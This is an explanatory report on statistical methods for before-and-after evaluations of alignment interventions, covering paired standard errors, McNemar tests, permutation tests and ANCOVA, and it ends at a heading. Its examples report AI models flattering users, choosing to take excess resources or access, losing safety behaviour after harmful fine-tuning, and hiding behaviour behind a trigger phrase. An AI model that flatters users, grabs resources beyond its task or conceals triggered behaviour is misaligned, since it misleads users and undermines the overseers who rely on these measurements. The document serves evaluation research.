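# Statistical pitfalls in before-and-after evaluations of alignment interventions

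## What a before-and-after evaluation measures

In a before-and-after evaluation, researchers test a language model, change it, run the same test again and compare the two scores. Work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies heavily on this design because researchers usually want to know whether a new technique made a model safer or more honest. The change is most often fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples. A change meant to improve a model's behaviour is called an alignment intervention. Medicine, psychology and education used this design long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and their statisticians had already identified most of its pitfalls.

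### One evaluation from start to finish

A common target for such interventions is sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce it in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. They started with a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of the numerical weights that determine how a model responds. They asked it 100 true/false questions twice, once plainly and once with a statement of the user's opinion, and its answer flipped on 23% of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 other questions and repeated the test with the same 100, and the new checkpoint's answer flipped on 4%. The first score is the baseline, and the later score minus the baseline is the change score, here −19 percentage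 points.

A simple program could mark those answers, since each one ended in "true" or "false". Open-ended answers need a person, or more often another language model, to judge whether each one is a failure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge in a study of fine-tuning that makes models worse, which involves the same steps. The tests included 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs. Qwen3.5-9B gave the acceptable reply 96.6% of the time after fine-tuning on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions, and 84.5% of the time after fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers to the same questions.

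Such a score depends on the test as much as on the model. Yang and colleagues ran three other sycophancy tests on the final checkpoint of SmolLM3-3B, the model with the 23% flip rate. It scored 43% on abandoning correct answers under pressure, 75% on flattering people who ask for advice, and 92% on agreeing with a user's stated opinions. None of the four figures is *the* sycophancy rate of SmolLM3-3B. A before-and-after evaluation partly avoids this problem by using the same test both times, so only the difference between the scores needs to be meaningful.

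A judge's bias also cancels out of the difference if it adds the same amount to every score in both rounds. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same in both rounds, but some stable biases don't. For example, a judge that misses one in five flattering answers in both rounds will measure a fall from 20% to 10% as a fall from 16% to 8%.

### Why one prompt can pass once and fail the next time

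A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. One answer sampled this way is called a generation. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At 1 it draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, at lower values it picks the likeliest tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding. The random seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same checkpoint may correct a user with one seed and flatter the same user with another.

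Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often verdicts change for this reason. The study put 876 harmful requests to four open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the five seeds. Over all 20 attempts, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 fully compliant replies. Inconsistency also varied widely by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material got inconsistent labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

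At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests still changed label across seeds. Some of those changes came from inconsistent labelling by the judge. Much of the rest probably comes from the hardware and software that run the model. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When Horace He replaced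 the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### The measurement model

The standard way to handle this is to separate what a checkpoint tends to do from what it happened to do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each question's score as a mean plus a random part that averages zero. For a pass/fail test, the mean is the true failure rate *p*: the share of failures the checkpoint would show on that prompt over unlimited generations. What researchers have is the observed failure rate, the share of failures among the *K* generations they actually sampled. So:

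observed failure rate = *p* + noise, where the noise has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

If a prompt has a true failure rate of 20% and is sampled ten times, the noise variance of its observed rate is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. The standard deviation is therefore 12.6 percentage points, so an observed rate of 10% or 30% would be unsurprising. Noise is largest at a true rate of 50% and vanishes at 0 and 100%, which fits Larsen's finding that labels vary on borderline requests and stay stable on clear ones. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many generations.

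The formula assumes that the generations are independent and that *p* stays constant during measurement, but either assumption can fail. Kaplan found that measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a good reason to run both rounds of a test on the same machine.

Most evaluations report an average over *N* prompts, and the standard error measures the uncertainty in that average. An estimate's standard error is the standard deviation it would show if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times. For an average, it equals the standard deviation of the prompts' scores divided by √*N*. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% interval, which would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. Miller includes choosing the prompts in the repeated procedure and treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool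 of possible prompts.

Researchers can check all this by testing a model against itself. Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer the full set of self-interest questions twice. Nothing had changed between the two samples, yet the scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected error rate of 5%. Very little of the noise came from the judge, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies.

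### An invented test for flattery

This report illustrates every method and pitfall with one invented numerical example, so the true answers are known. The test has 400 prompts that each give the model an opportunity to flatter the user, and a generation fails if the judge finds flattery in it. The true failure rate varies across prompts, following a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 100% and is concentrated near 0 with a long tail. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation is about 21 percentage points. A third of the prompts fail less than 5% of the time, half fail less than 12% of the time, and roughly one in nine fails more than half the time.

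The choice of curve has some support, since Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that Beta distributions fit the spread of per-question success rates well. Wang's data came only from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the shape of the curve for flattery remains an assumption.

How well do the observed rates tell the 400 prompts apart? The measure for this is reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences rather than measurement noise. Nieser and Harris (2024), in *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, show that under simple assumptions it also equals the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same things. They had hospitals in mind, with patients in the role that generations play here, but the algebra is the same. In the flattery test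 the true rates have a variance of 0.0457. The noise variance, averaged over prompts, is 0.1143/*K*, which is 2.5 times as large when *K* is 1. Therefore:

reliability = 0.0457 / (0.0457 + 0.1143/*K*) = *K*/(*K* + 2.5)

The 2.5 is the sum of the two Beta parameters, 0.5 and 2, and would differ for another set of prompts. With parameters that sum to 1, as Wang's rule of thumb assumes, a single generation per prompt would already give a reliability of 0.50.

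| Generations per prompt (*K*) | Reliability of the prompts' scores | Noise at a prompt with a true rate of 20% (standard deviation) | Standard error of the average, for a wider pool of prompts | Standard error of the average, for these 400 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 40 points | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.80 | 12.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 0.94 | 6.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

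In the row for one generation, reliability is very low, at 0.29, yet the average is accurate to about plus or minus 4 points at 95% confidence. This is possible because the noise that makes a single prompt's score unreliable mostly cancels when averaged over 400 prompts. Reliability here measures how well the test separates one prompt from another, and it does not directly measure how well the test separates two checkpoints.

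A score can be highly reliable and still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. A judge that scores ordinary politeness as flattery would make the same kind of consistent error.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the noise. Lowering the temperature changes the behaviour under test and may turn a range of tendencies into all-or-nothing results. Suppose each answer in the flattery test were a single token. At temperature 0, every prompt with a true rate below 50% would pass and every prompt above it would fail, so the measured average would be about 12% instead of 20%. A prompt whose true rate fell from 40% to 10% would pass in both rounds and show no change. Mytsyk and colleagues decoded greedily, so the fall they measured, from 23% to 4%, applies to the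 model at temperature 0. Users who sample at a higher temperature might see a larger or smaller fall.

### Three claims that one result can seem to support

"Fine-tuning reduced flattery" may mean that this checkpoint flatters less on average, that its response to a particular prompt became less flattering, or that the training method reduces flattery. Each claim requires different evidence.

The claim about the average is the easiest to support. Mytsyk and colleagues used the same 100 questions in both rounds. Even if we ignore the pairing, the 19-point fall has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 28 points, so chance in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation for the fall.

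A claim about one prompt requires many generations from that prompt. If the flattery test is run twice on the same unchanged checkpoint, with one generation per prompt each time, about 91 of the 400 prompts will get a different label on the second run. About 46 of these will seem to have improved, and about as many will seem to have gotten worse. Anyone who reads through the apparently improved prompts to find what an intervention fixed will be trying to explain random variation.

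Most readers care about the claim about the method, which extends beyond the two checkpoints being compared. A fine-tuning recipe is partly random, since the seed can affect the order of the examples and other details, so each training run produces a somewhat different model. The number of training runs, *R*, therefore matters as well as *N* and *K*. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration once. They also applied the method to four other base models, which is a kind of replication, and in a run with one of these, Phi-3, the sampled answers all came to agree and learning stopped. Kaplan repeated the fully harmful fine-tune of Qwen with a second seed and got nearly the same drop, 12.4 points against 12.1.

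Claims about a method also need a control that isolates the part thought to cause the effect. Sham fine-tuning is one such control, which repeats the training procedure without the content being tested. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on harmful medical advice refused 62%, and the version trained on correct advice refused 79%. With 35 requests, the 8-point drop after training on correct advice is within the noise. If it is real, fine-tuning itself caused about a third of the apparent damage.

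### Four pitfalls and four views

Subtracting one noisy score from another combines the noise of both and removes much of what they have in common, so a change score can be much less reliable than either score alone. If researchers select prompts that failed often at baseline, those prompts will tend to fail less often on a retest even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Results vary across both sampled generations and training seeds, so a margin of error that accounts only for the generations may be far too narrow. Scores near 0% or 100% have little room to move, and the resulting floor and ceiling effects can hide a real change or make two equal changes look different.

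Researchers disagree about what to do. The simplest approach is to compare average failure rates on the same prompts and draw no conclusions about individual prompts. Others would adjust for the baseline with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which regresses the later score on the baseline and on whether the model received the intervention. A clinical tradition instead tests each case separately with the reliable change index (RCI), which divides a change score by the standard error expected from measurement noise alone. Still others argue that no formula can make up for too little data, and that the money should be spent on more generations and more training runs.

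## Comparing average failure rates on the same prompts

The simplest way to measure a change is to average the failure rates of all the prompts in each round and subtract one average from the other. Noise widens the margin of error but does not bias the result, because on any one prompt it averages zero in both rounds. The expected change score for each prompt therefore equals the true change, and the same is true of the average over 400 prompts. This holds at any reliability, including the 0.29 of the flattery test with one generation per prompt.

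The argument holds only if researchers choose the prompts without regard to their baseline results. Otherwise, regression to the mean will bias the comparison.

Statisticians already know all of this, but language-model researchers long tended to report one score per model and call the higher one better. In 2024, Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published an article explaining the alternative to them, and most later work on the subject builds on it or disputes it. For comparing two models, he mainly advises calculating the difference on each question first and basing the margin of error on those differences.

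### The paired standard error

Let *d* be a prompt's change score and *D* the average of all *N* change scores. Then:

paired standard error = √( variance of *d* / *N* ), where the variance of *d* is the sum of (*d* − *D*)² over all prompts, divided by *N* − 1

This is the ordinary standard error of an average, applied to differences. It is usually smaller than the unpaired version because

variance of *d* = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance of before and after

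An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term, the covariance. The noise in one round is independent of the noise in the other, so the covariance comes entirely from the prompts' true failure rates. Most prompts that elicited flattery before fine-tuning still elicit it afterwards.

In the flattery test with one generation per prompt, the scores in each round have a variance of 0.16, of which 0.0457 comes from true differences between prompts. If the checkpoint hasn't changed, the covariance between rounds is also 0.0457. The variance of a change score is then 0.32 − 0.0914 = 0.2286, compared with 0.32 without pairing. Dividing by 400, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.7 points with pairing and 5.5 without. Wang gets the same result by showing that when a model is compared with itself, the variance of the difference is twice the average of *p*(1 − *p*).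 With one generation per prompt, that quantity is also the probability that a prompt changes label between rounds, so about 91 of the 400 prompts change label by chance.

Pairing helps much more when researchers also sample more generations:

| Generations per prompt (*K*) | 95% margin, paired | 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 40 | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |

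Extra generations reduce the sampling noise but not the differences between prompts, which pairing removes. Without pairing, the right-hand column therefore barely changes after ten generations. Wang found a similar pattern in real data from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models with scores near 50% had to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable. Pairing cut this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers cut it to between 2 and 4.

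The table describes an unchanged checkpoint. A real intervention affects some prompts more than others, which adds a variance that extra generations can't reduce. Miller's formula for planning a test includes it:

*N* = 7.85 × (variance of the true changes + average noise before/*K* + average noise after/*K*) / (change to detect)²

Here "noise" means the variance of a single generation, *p*(1 − *p*), and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the value for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose fine-tuning cuts every true failure rate in the flattery test by a quarter, so that the average falls from 20% to 15%. The formula gives a requirement of about 690 prompts with one generation per prompt, or about 350 with two. The planned test, with 400 prompts and one generation each, would detect this useful improvement only 57% of the time.

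Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and on that basis recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The general advice still holds, since most alignment tests are smaller than that.

### Counting the prompts that changed label

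With one pass/fail generation per prompt, there is an even simpler calculation, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose the flattery test gives these results before and after an intervention:

| | Passed after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 275 | 36 |
| **Failed before** | 55 | 34 |

The failure rate fell by 4.75 points, from 22.25% to 17.5%. That drop comes entirely from the 55 prompts that improved and the 36 that got worse, since the other 309 had the same label in both rounds. If the checkpoint hadn't changed, a prompt with failure probability *p* would be as likely to fail and then pass as to pass and then fail, because both have probability *p*(1 − *p*). The direction of each label change would be a fair coin toss, so we can test the drop by calculating how often 91 tosses split at least as unevenly as 55 to 36.

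McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (55 − 36)²/(55 + 36) = 3.97. Comparing it with a chi-square distribution, the standard reference curve for such statistics, gives a p-value of 0.046, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.059. The two p-values fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold but describe the same evidence. By the exact calculation, an unchanged checkpoint would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 17 attempts. The paired standard error gives a similarly borderline result, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 9.4 points. An unpaired analysis of the same answers would give an interval from −0.8 to 10.3.

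Sometimes the published totals are enough to show that a change is statistically significant. In the sycophancy test by Mytsyk and colleagues, failures fell from 23 to 4 on the same 100 questions, so at most 23 questions improved and at most 4 got worse. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0003 for that split, and every other split consistent with the totals gives a smaller value. For smaller changes the totals won't be enough, so researchers should publish how many questions improved and how many got worse.

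### How small a change the method can find

The largest demonstration comes from a related problem. Companies often modify a model to make it cheaper to run, typically by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and want to know whether it has become less accurate. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used an exact McNemar test to check this. They ran Llama-3.1 8B and modified versions of it on the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They also tested the larger Llama-3.3 70B on 20,282 of those questions.

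Their controls were changes that should make no difference in theory, such as repeating the same command or moving the model to different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of questions still changed label, and the test flagged none of these cases. Four of their comparisons show how it works:

| Comparison with the original model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Changed label | Fall in accuracy | p-value |
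|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command repeated | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit version of the model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit storage of the text being processed | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit storage of the text being processed | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of label changes, but losses clearly outnumber gains only in the third. An alarm based only on the number of changed answers would not have distinguished the two.

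The last row is the basis for Kübler and colleagues' claim that the method can confidently detect a fall of 0.3 points. The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. McNemar's statistic for a split of 453 to 395 is 3.97, the same as for the split of 55 to 36 in the flattery example. The p-value is lower than in that example mainly because the test is one-sided, counting only splits in the direction of harm. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.05. The evidence for the fall of 0.79 points is much stronger, since chance would almost never produce it.

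A one-sided test makes sense for Kübler and colleagues, who only wanted to know whether a model got worse, but less so for an alignment intervention, which may backfire. Researchers who test only for improvement cannot detect harm, and those who choose the direction after seeing the results double their rate of false alarms.

When a model is tested on several benchmarks, a fall on one can disappear in the total. Kübler and colleagues therefore used three tests. The first pools all the questions, the second looks at the benchmark with the clearest fall, and the third combines the separate p-values using a standard formula called Fisher's method. In simulations, pooling worked best when scores fell slightly on every benchmark, and the second test worked best when they fell on only one. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could in principle triple the 5% rate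 of false alarms, though the increase was smaller in their simulations. For the 70B model in the table, two of the p-values were below 0.05, and Fisher's method gave 0.076. Someone who tests an intervention on flattery, honesty and refusals faces the same choice of test, and should make it before seeing the scores.

These label changes were rare partly because such benchmarks normally run at temperature 0. Under ordinary sampling, 23% of the prompts in the flattery test change label even when the model stays the same. The margin of error grows with the square root of that share, so a safety test run this way needs more prompts or more generations to reach the same precision.

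### More than one generation, or more than pass and fail

McNemar's test doesn't apply directly when each prompt has several generations. Treating 400 prompts with ten generations each as 4,000 prompts can make the results look far more certain than they are. Kübler and colleagues describe the extreme case in which every repetition gives the same answer. The repetitions add no information, yet the p-value shrinks towards zero as they accumulate.

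The remedy is to average the generations for each prompt first, then either use the paired standard error or run a permutation test. In a permutation test, a program swaps the before and after scores for a random selection of prompts, recalculates the average change, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a change at least as large as the observed one. The test relies on the same reasoning as McNemar's test, that the "before" and "after" labels would be interchangeable if the intervention had no effect.

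The same test works for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of flattery from 0 to 10. Reducing these scores to pass or fail can weaken the evidence for a difference. Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed Llama model with the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The compressed model scored about 4 points lower. The permutation test gave p = 0.00001 on the full scores and p = 0.042 on the same scores converted to pass or fail.

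They also recommend saving money by dropping questions whose label is unlikely to change. They ran the original 8B model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 got the same label every time. Removing these nearly halved the cost and kept more than 85% of the label changes that two compressed versions had produced. This is riskier in alignment work. A newly acquired habit of flattery would show up on prompts that never drew flattery at baseline, and a test without those prompts can't detect it. Dropping prompts also inflates the average change, because most of the dropped prompts show no change.

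### Small tests

Pairing is especially valuable when a test has few prompts, and many safety tests have 100 or fewer. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. They tested each model before and after on the same 100 questions in each of six other languages. The study tested ability rather than safety, but the design is the same. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

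DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 75 to 81 correct answers in Amharic, with six questions improving and none getting worse. The paired 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points. Treating the two rounds as independent would give an interval from about −5 to 17, too wide to show whether the model improved. Pairing helped so much because Haj Ahmed and colleagues used the model's most probable answer to each question, which eliminated sampling noise. Pairing would help less with sampled answers.

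Haj Ahmed and colleagues' results also show a weakness in the formula for the paired standard error. In Hebrew, Korean and French, the model Qwen3-8B answered exactly the same questions correctly before and after fine-tuning. Because no labels changed, the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that 100 questions are enough to prove that fine-tuning had no effect. The researchers use their intervals only to describe the data and avoid drawing conclusions from them, which is wise in these cases.

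Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this problem is general. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve, which justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval. With few values, the approximation is poor. Bowyer et al. simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, they did so only 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse on smaller tests, and pairing did not fix the problem.

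For a single pass rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and then updates on the data, or the Wilson interval, an older method whose intervals never have zero width. For Qwen3-8B, which had zero label changes in 100 questions, the Wilson interval for the true share is 0 to 3.7%, so a real change of a few points remains possible. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between rounds. Their simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods because the simulated scores came from the same distribution that those methods assume. When they varied the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

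Missing the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a modest error, and Wang considers the approximation adequate at 100 questions except for very small p-values. But for a paired test, the number of label changes matters more than the number of prompts. The flattery test has about 91 label changes, which is plenty for the approximation. A test of rare behaviour might have 1,000 prompts but only five label changes, and would then need the exact test.

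### Related prompts

All these formulas treat the prompts as independent, but test designers often write them in groups. Kaplan's test of whether models seek excess resources, for instance, used 30 questions in six wordings each. The answers to six versions of one question contain less information than the answers to six separate questions. Miller borrowed the usual correction from the social sciences:

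clustered paired standard error = (1/*N*) × √( sum over groups of (the group's total of *d* − *D*)² )

Unlike the ordinary formula, the clustered one adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. The standard error grows if the prompts in a group tend to move together, because their deviations accumulate, but it barely changes if they move independently, because the deviations mostly cancel. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one for single models' scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

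Grouping matters less in a before-and-after comparison, because pairing removes whatever makes one group harder than another in both rounds. But fine-tuning still tends to affect some groups more than others. Suppose the 400 flattery prompts were really 100 situations in four wordings each, and the true change varied between situations with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten generations per prompt, the correct 95% margin would be about 2.5 points, but the ordinary formula would give 1.8. With one generation, the two would be almost equal, at 5.1 and 4.8, because most of the uncertainty would come from sampling noise. Teams that run more generations per prompt therefore have more reason to correct for groups. The correction also needs many groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are too narrow in small tests as well.

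### Comparing whole distributions

An average can stay the same while the behaviour behind it changes. If a judge rates flattery from 0 to 1, a model that was mildly flattering on every prompt could become blunt on most and extremely flattering on a few, with the same mean score. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for such changes that compares the full distribution of scores from two versions of a model.

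The method works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1. For each new batch of prompts, both models answer and a program scores the answers. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, sets the bet on how the two sets of scores will differ. The test declares a change if the stake reaches 20. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as they have an answer, which would produce far too many false alarms with an ordinary p-value. They can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores differences below a chosen size.

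Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. They then tested whether each checkpoint's answers differed measurably in toxicity from the original model's, using up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered checkpoints. When they compared a model with itself under different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

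For pass/fail labels, the failure rate determines the whole distribution, so the method's sensitivity to the distribution's shape adds nothing. Its remaining advantages are early stopping and the tolerance setting. Richter and colleagues warn that it will miss highly isolated changes, such as new behavior that appears only after a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain.

### Which prompts changed, and why

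The 8-bit version of Llama 8B had the same accuracy as the original, yet 8.7% of questions changed label, compared with 1.3% when the original was run twice. Compression evidently altered many answers, with about as many becoming correct as becoming incorrect. An alignment intervention could likewise stop a model from flattering people about their essays but start it flattering them about their health, leaving the average failure rate unchanged.

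A clear change in the average also does not show which prompts were responsible. In the flattery example, 55 prompts improved, but about 46 would be expected to improve by chance alone.

A small p-value does not establish what caused a change, so it cannot replace a control or further training runs. Haj Ahmed and colleagues tested whether training on Arabic helps a model with related languages. After the training, GPT-OSS-120B gained 44 points in Hebrew (paired 95% interval 33 to 55), but it also gained 33 points in French, which is unrelated to Arabic. The untrained model improved by a similar amount across the six languages when it could reason before answering. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly taught the model how to handle the question format.

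## Adjusting for the baseline with analysis of covariance

When a study has a comparison group, such as the French questions in Haj Ahmed and colleagues' study, researchers have a baseline and a later score for both the treated cases and the controls. They can compare the later scores alone, subtract the baseline from each later score, or adjust for the baselines by regression (ANCOVA). Statisticians who work on randomised trials mostly recommend ANCOVA.

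### The regression and its slope

In the simplest version, each patient or prompt supplies one row of data:

after = *a* + *b* × before + *c* × treated

The last variable is 1 for treated cases and 0 for controls, so *c*, the estimated effect, is the difference in second-round scores between a treated case and a control with the same baseline. The slope *b* is the share of a baseline difference that carries over to the second round. If *b* is 0.8 and one control prompt scored 10 points above another at baseline, the expected gap in the second round is 8 points.

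Senn (2006), in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, sets out the options in a way that makes them versions of one calculation:

estimated effect = gap between the groups after − *k* × gap between the groups before

Setting *k* to 0 ignores the baseline, and setting it to 1 compares change scores. ANCOVA estimates *k* from the data as the slope *b*.

A slope below 1 is normal even when nothing has changed, because part of any baseline difference is noise that won't recur. In the flattery test with ten generations per prompt, if the checkpoint is unchanged, a prompt's expected later failure rate is 4% plus 0.8 times its observed baseline rate. That is 4% for a prompt that failed 0 times out of 10 and 84% for one that failed all 10 times. The slope here equals the reliability of the scores, so it is lower with fewer generations. Clifton and Clifton (2019) show in *The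 correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that, in general, change scores correlate with the baseline, usually negatively, so cases that started high tend to show the largest falls.

### The case from randomised trials

Random assignment gives both groups the same expected baseline, but in any single trial one group usually starts somewhat worse. Suppose a team randomly picks 200 of the flattery prompts, trains the model on situations like them, and keeps the other 200 as controls. By chance, the treated prompts start at 22% and the controls at 18%. If the training does nothing, the expected gap afterwards is 3.2 points, because 80% of the original 4-point gap persists. Comparing only the final scores would show 3.2 points of harm, and comparing change scores would show 0.8 points of benefit. ANCOVA subtracts the expected 3.2-point gap and shows no effect.

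Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, made this argument to doctors with data from a trial of acupuncture. The trial had randomly given 52 patients with shoulder pain either real or sham acupuncture and scored them on a 100-point scale, where higher was better. The acupuncture group happened to start with better scores. The original researchers compared change scores, which in Vickers and Altman's view underestimated the benefit. Their regression gave:

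later score = 24 + 0.71 × baseline + 12.7 × acupuncture

A patient who started at 50 would be expected to reach 72.2 with acupuncture and 59.5 with the sham. The estimated benefit is the difference, 12.7 points.

Senn argues that a randomised trial needs to correct the imbalance in the *observed* baseline scores, noise included. This answers the objection from some statisticians that noise in the baseline must bias the adjustment. In the example with baselines of 22% and 18%, some of the 4-point gap is luck, and a slope estimated from equally noisy scores correctly removes only the part that will recur.

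A constant *c* is a simplification because the effect may vary with the baseline. If fine-tuning cut every true failure rate by a quarter, the expected effect would be 5 points for prompts with an observed baseline of 20% and 13 points for those at 60%. In a randomised comparison with equal groups, *c* still estimates the average effect, and researchers can add a term for before × treated to see how the effect varies with the baseline. Senn notes that the assumption of a constant effect matters more when researchers used the baseline to decide who got the treatment.

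Researchers often avoid choosing a value of *k* by testing each group against its own baseline and comparing the results. If flattery fell significantly after the intervention but not after sham fine-tuning, they conclude that the intervention worked. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used and can be highly misleading*, Bland and Altman (2011) use algebra and simulations to show that this reasoning is invalid. Suppose both kinds of training cause the same real fall, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Half the time, exactly one of the two results will be significant, and researchers will wrongly conclude that one kind of training worked better than the other.

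### How much precision the baseline adds

Even when the groups have the same average baseline score, ANCOVA estimates the effect more precisely than an analysis of later scores alone or of change scores. Suppose that the scores have the same variance in both rounds, and let *r* be the correlation between the before and after scores within each group. If we subtract *k* times the before score from each later score, the variance of the estimated effect, relative to using the later scores alone, is 1 + *k*² − 2*kr*. Change scores use *k* = 1, which gives 2(1 − *r*). The variance is smallest, at 1 − *r*², when *k* equals *r*, which is the slope ANCOVA estimates.

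| Correlation (*r*) | Later scores alone | Change scores, 2(1 − *r*) | ANCOVA, 1 − *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The required sample size is proportional to these numbers. Vickers and Altman give the example of a trial with *r* = 0.6, which would need 85 patients using later scores alone, 68 using change scores and 54 using ANCOVA. Typical correlations in medicine are lower. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 correlations from 20 trials that had asked patients about their health, and the average was 0.50. At that value, change scores require as many patients as later scores alone, while ANCOVA requires a quarter fewer.

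In the flattery test, *r* depends on the number of generations per prompt. With 200 treated prompts, 200 controls and one generation each, the 95% margin for the effect is 7.8 points from the later scores alone, 9.4 from change scores and 7.5 from ANCOVA. Change scores have the widest margin because the baseline they subtract is so noisy. With ten generations per prompt, the margins are 4.7, 3.0 and 2.8 points, so change scores and ANCOVA are both much more precise than the later scores alone, and the choice between them hardly matters.

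This is consistent with the earlier finding that pairing helps even with one generation per prompt, because that design had no control group and the baseline was the only thing to compare the later scores with. Here the control group provides the comparison, so the baseline is optional.

ANCOVA's advantage shrinks in very small studies because researchers have to estimate the slope. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, distinguish two penalties. With 20 cases, the extra uncertainty about the noise level is trivial, at 0.7% of the variance. Differences between the groups' average baselines add about 6% on average if the 20 cases are randomly assigned and their baselines are normally distributed. Together these penalties cancel ANCOVA's advantage over change scores once *r* exceeds roughly 0.87. This is close to the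 threshold of 0.8 above which Vickers and Altman consider change scores a reasonable alternative.

### Lord's paradox

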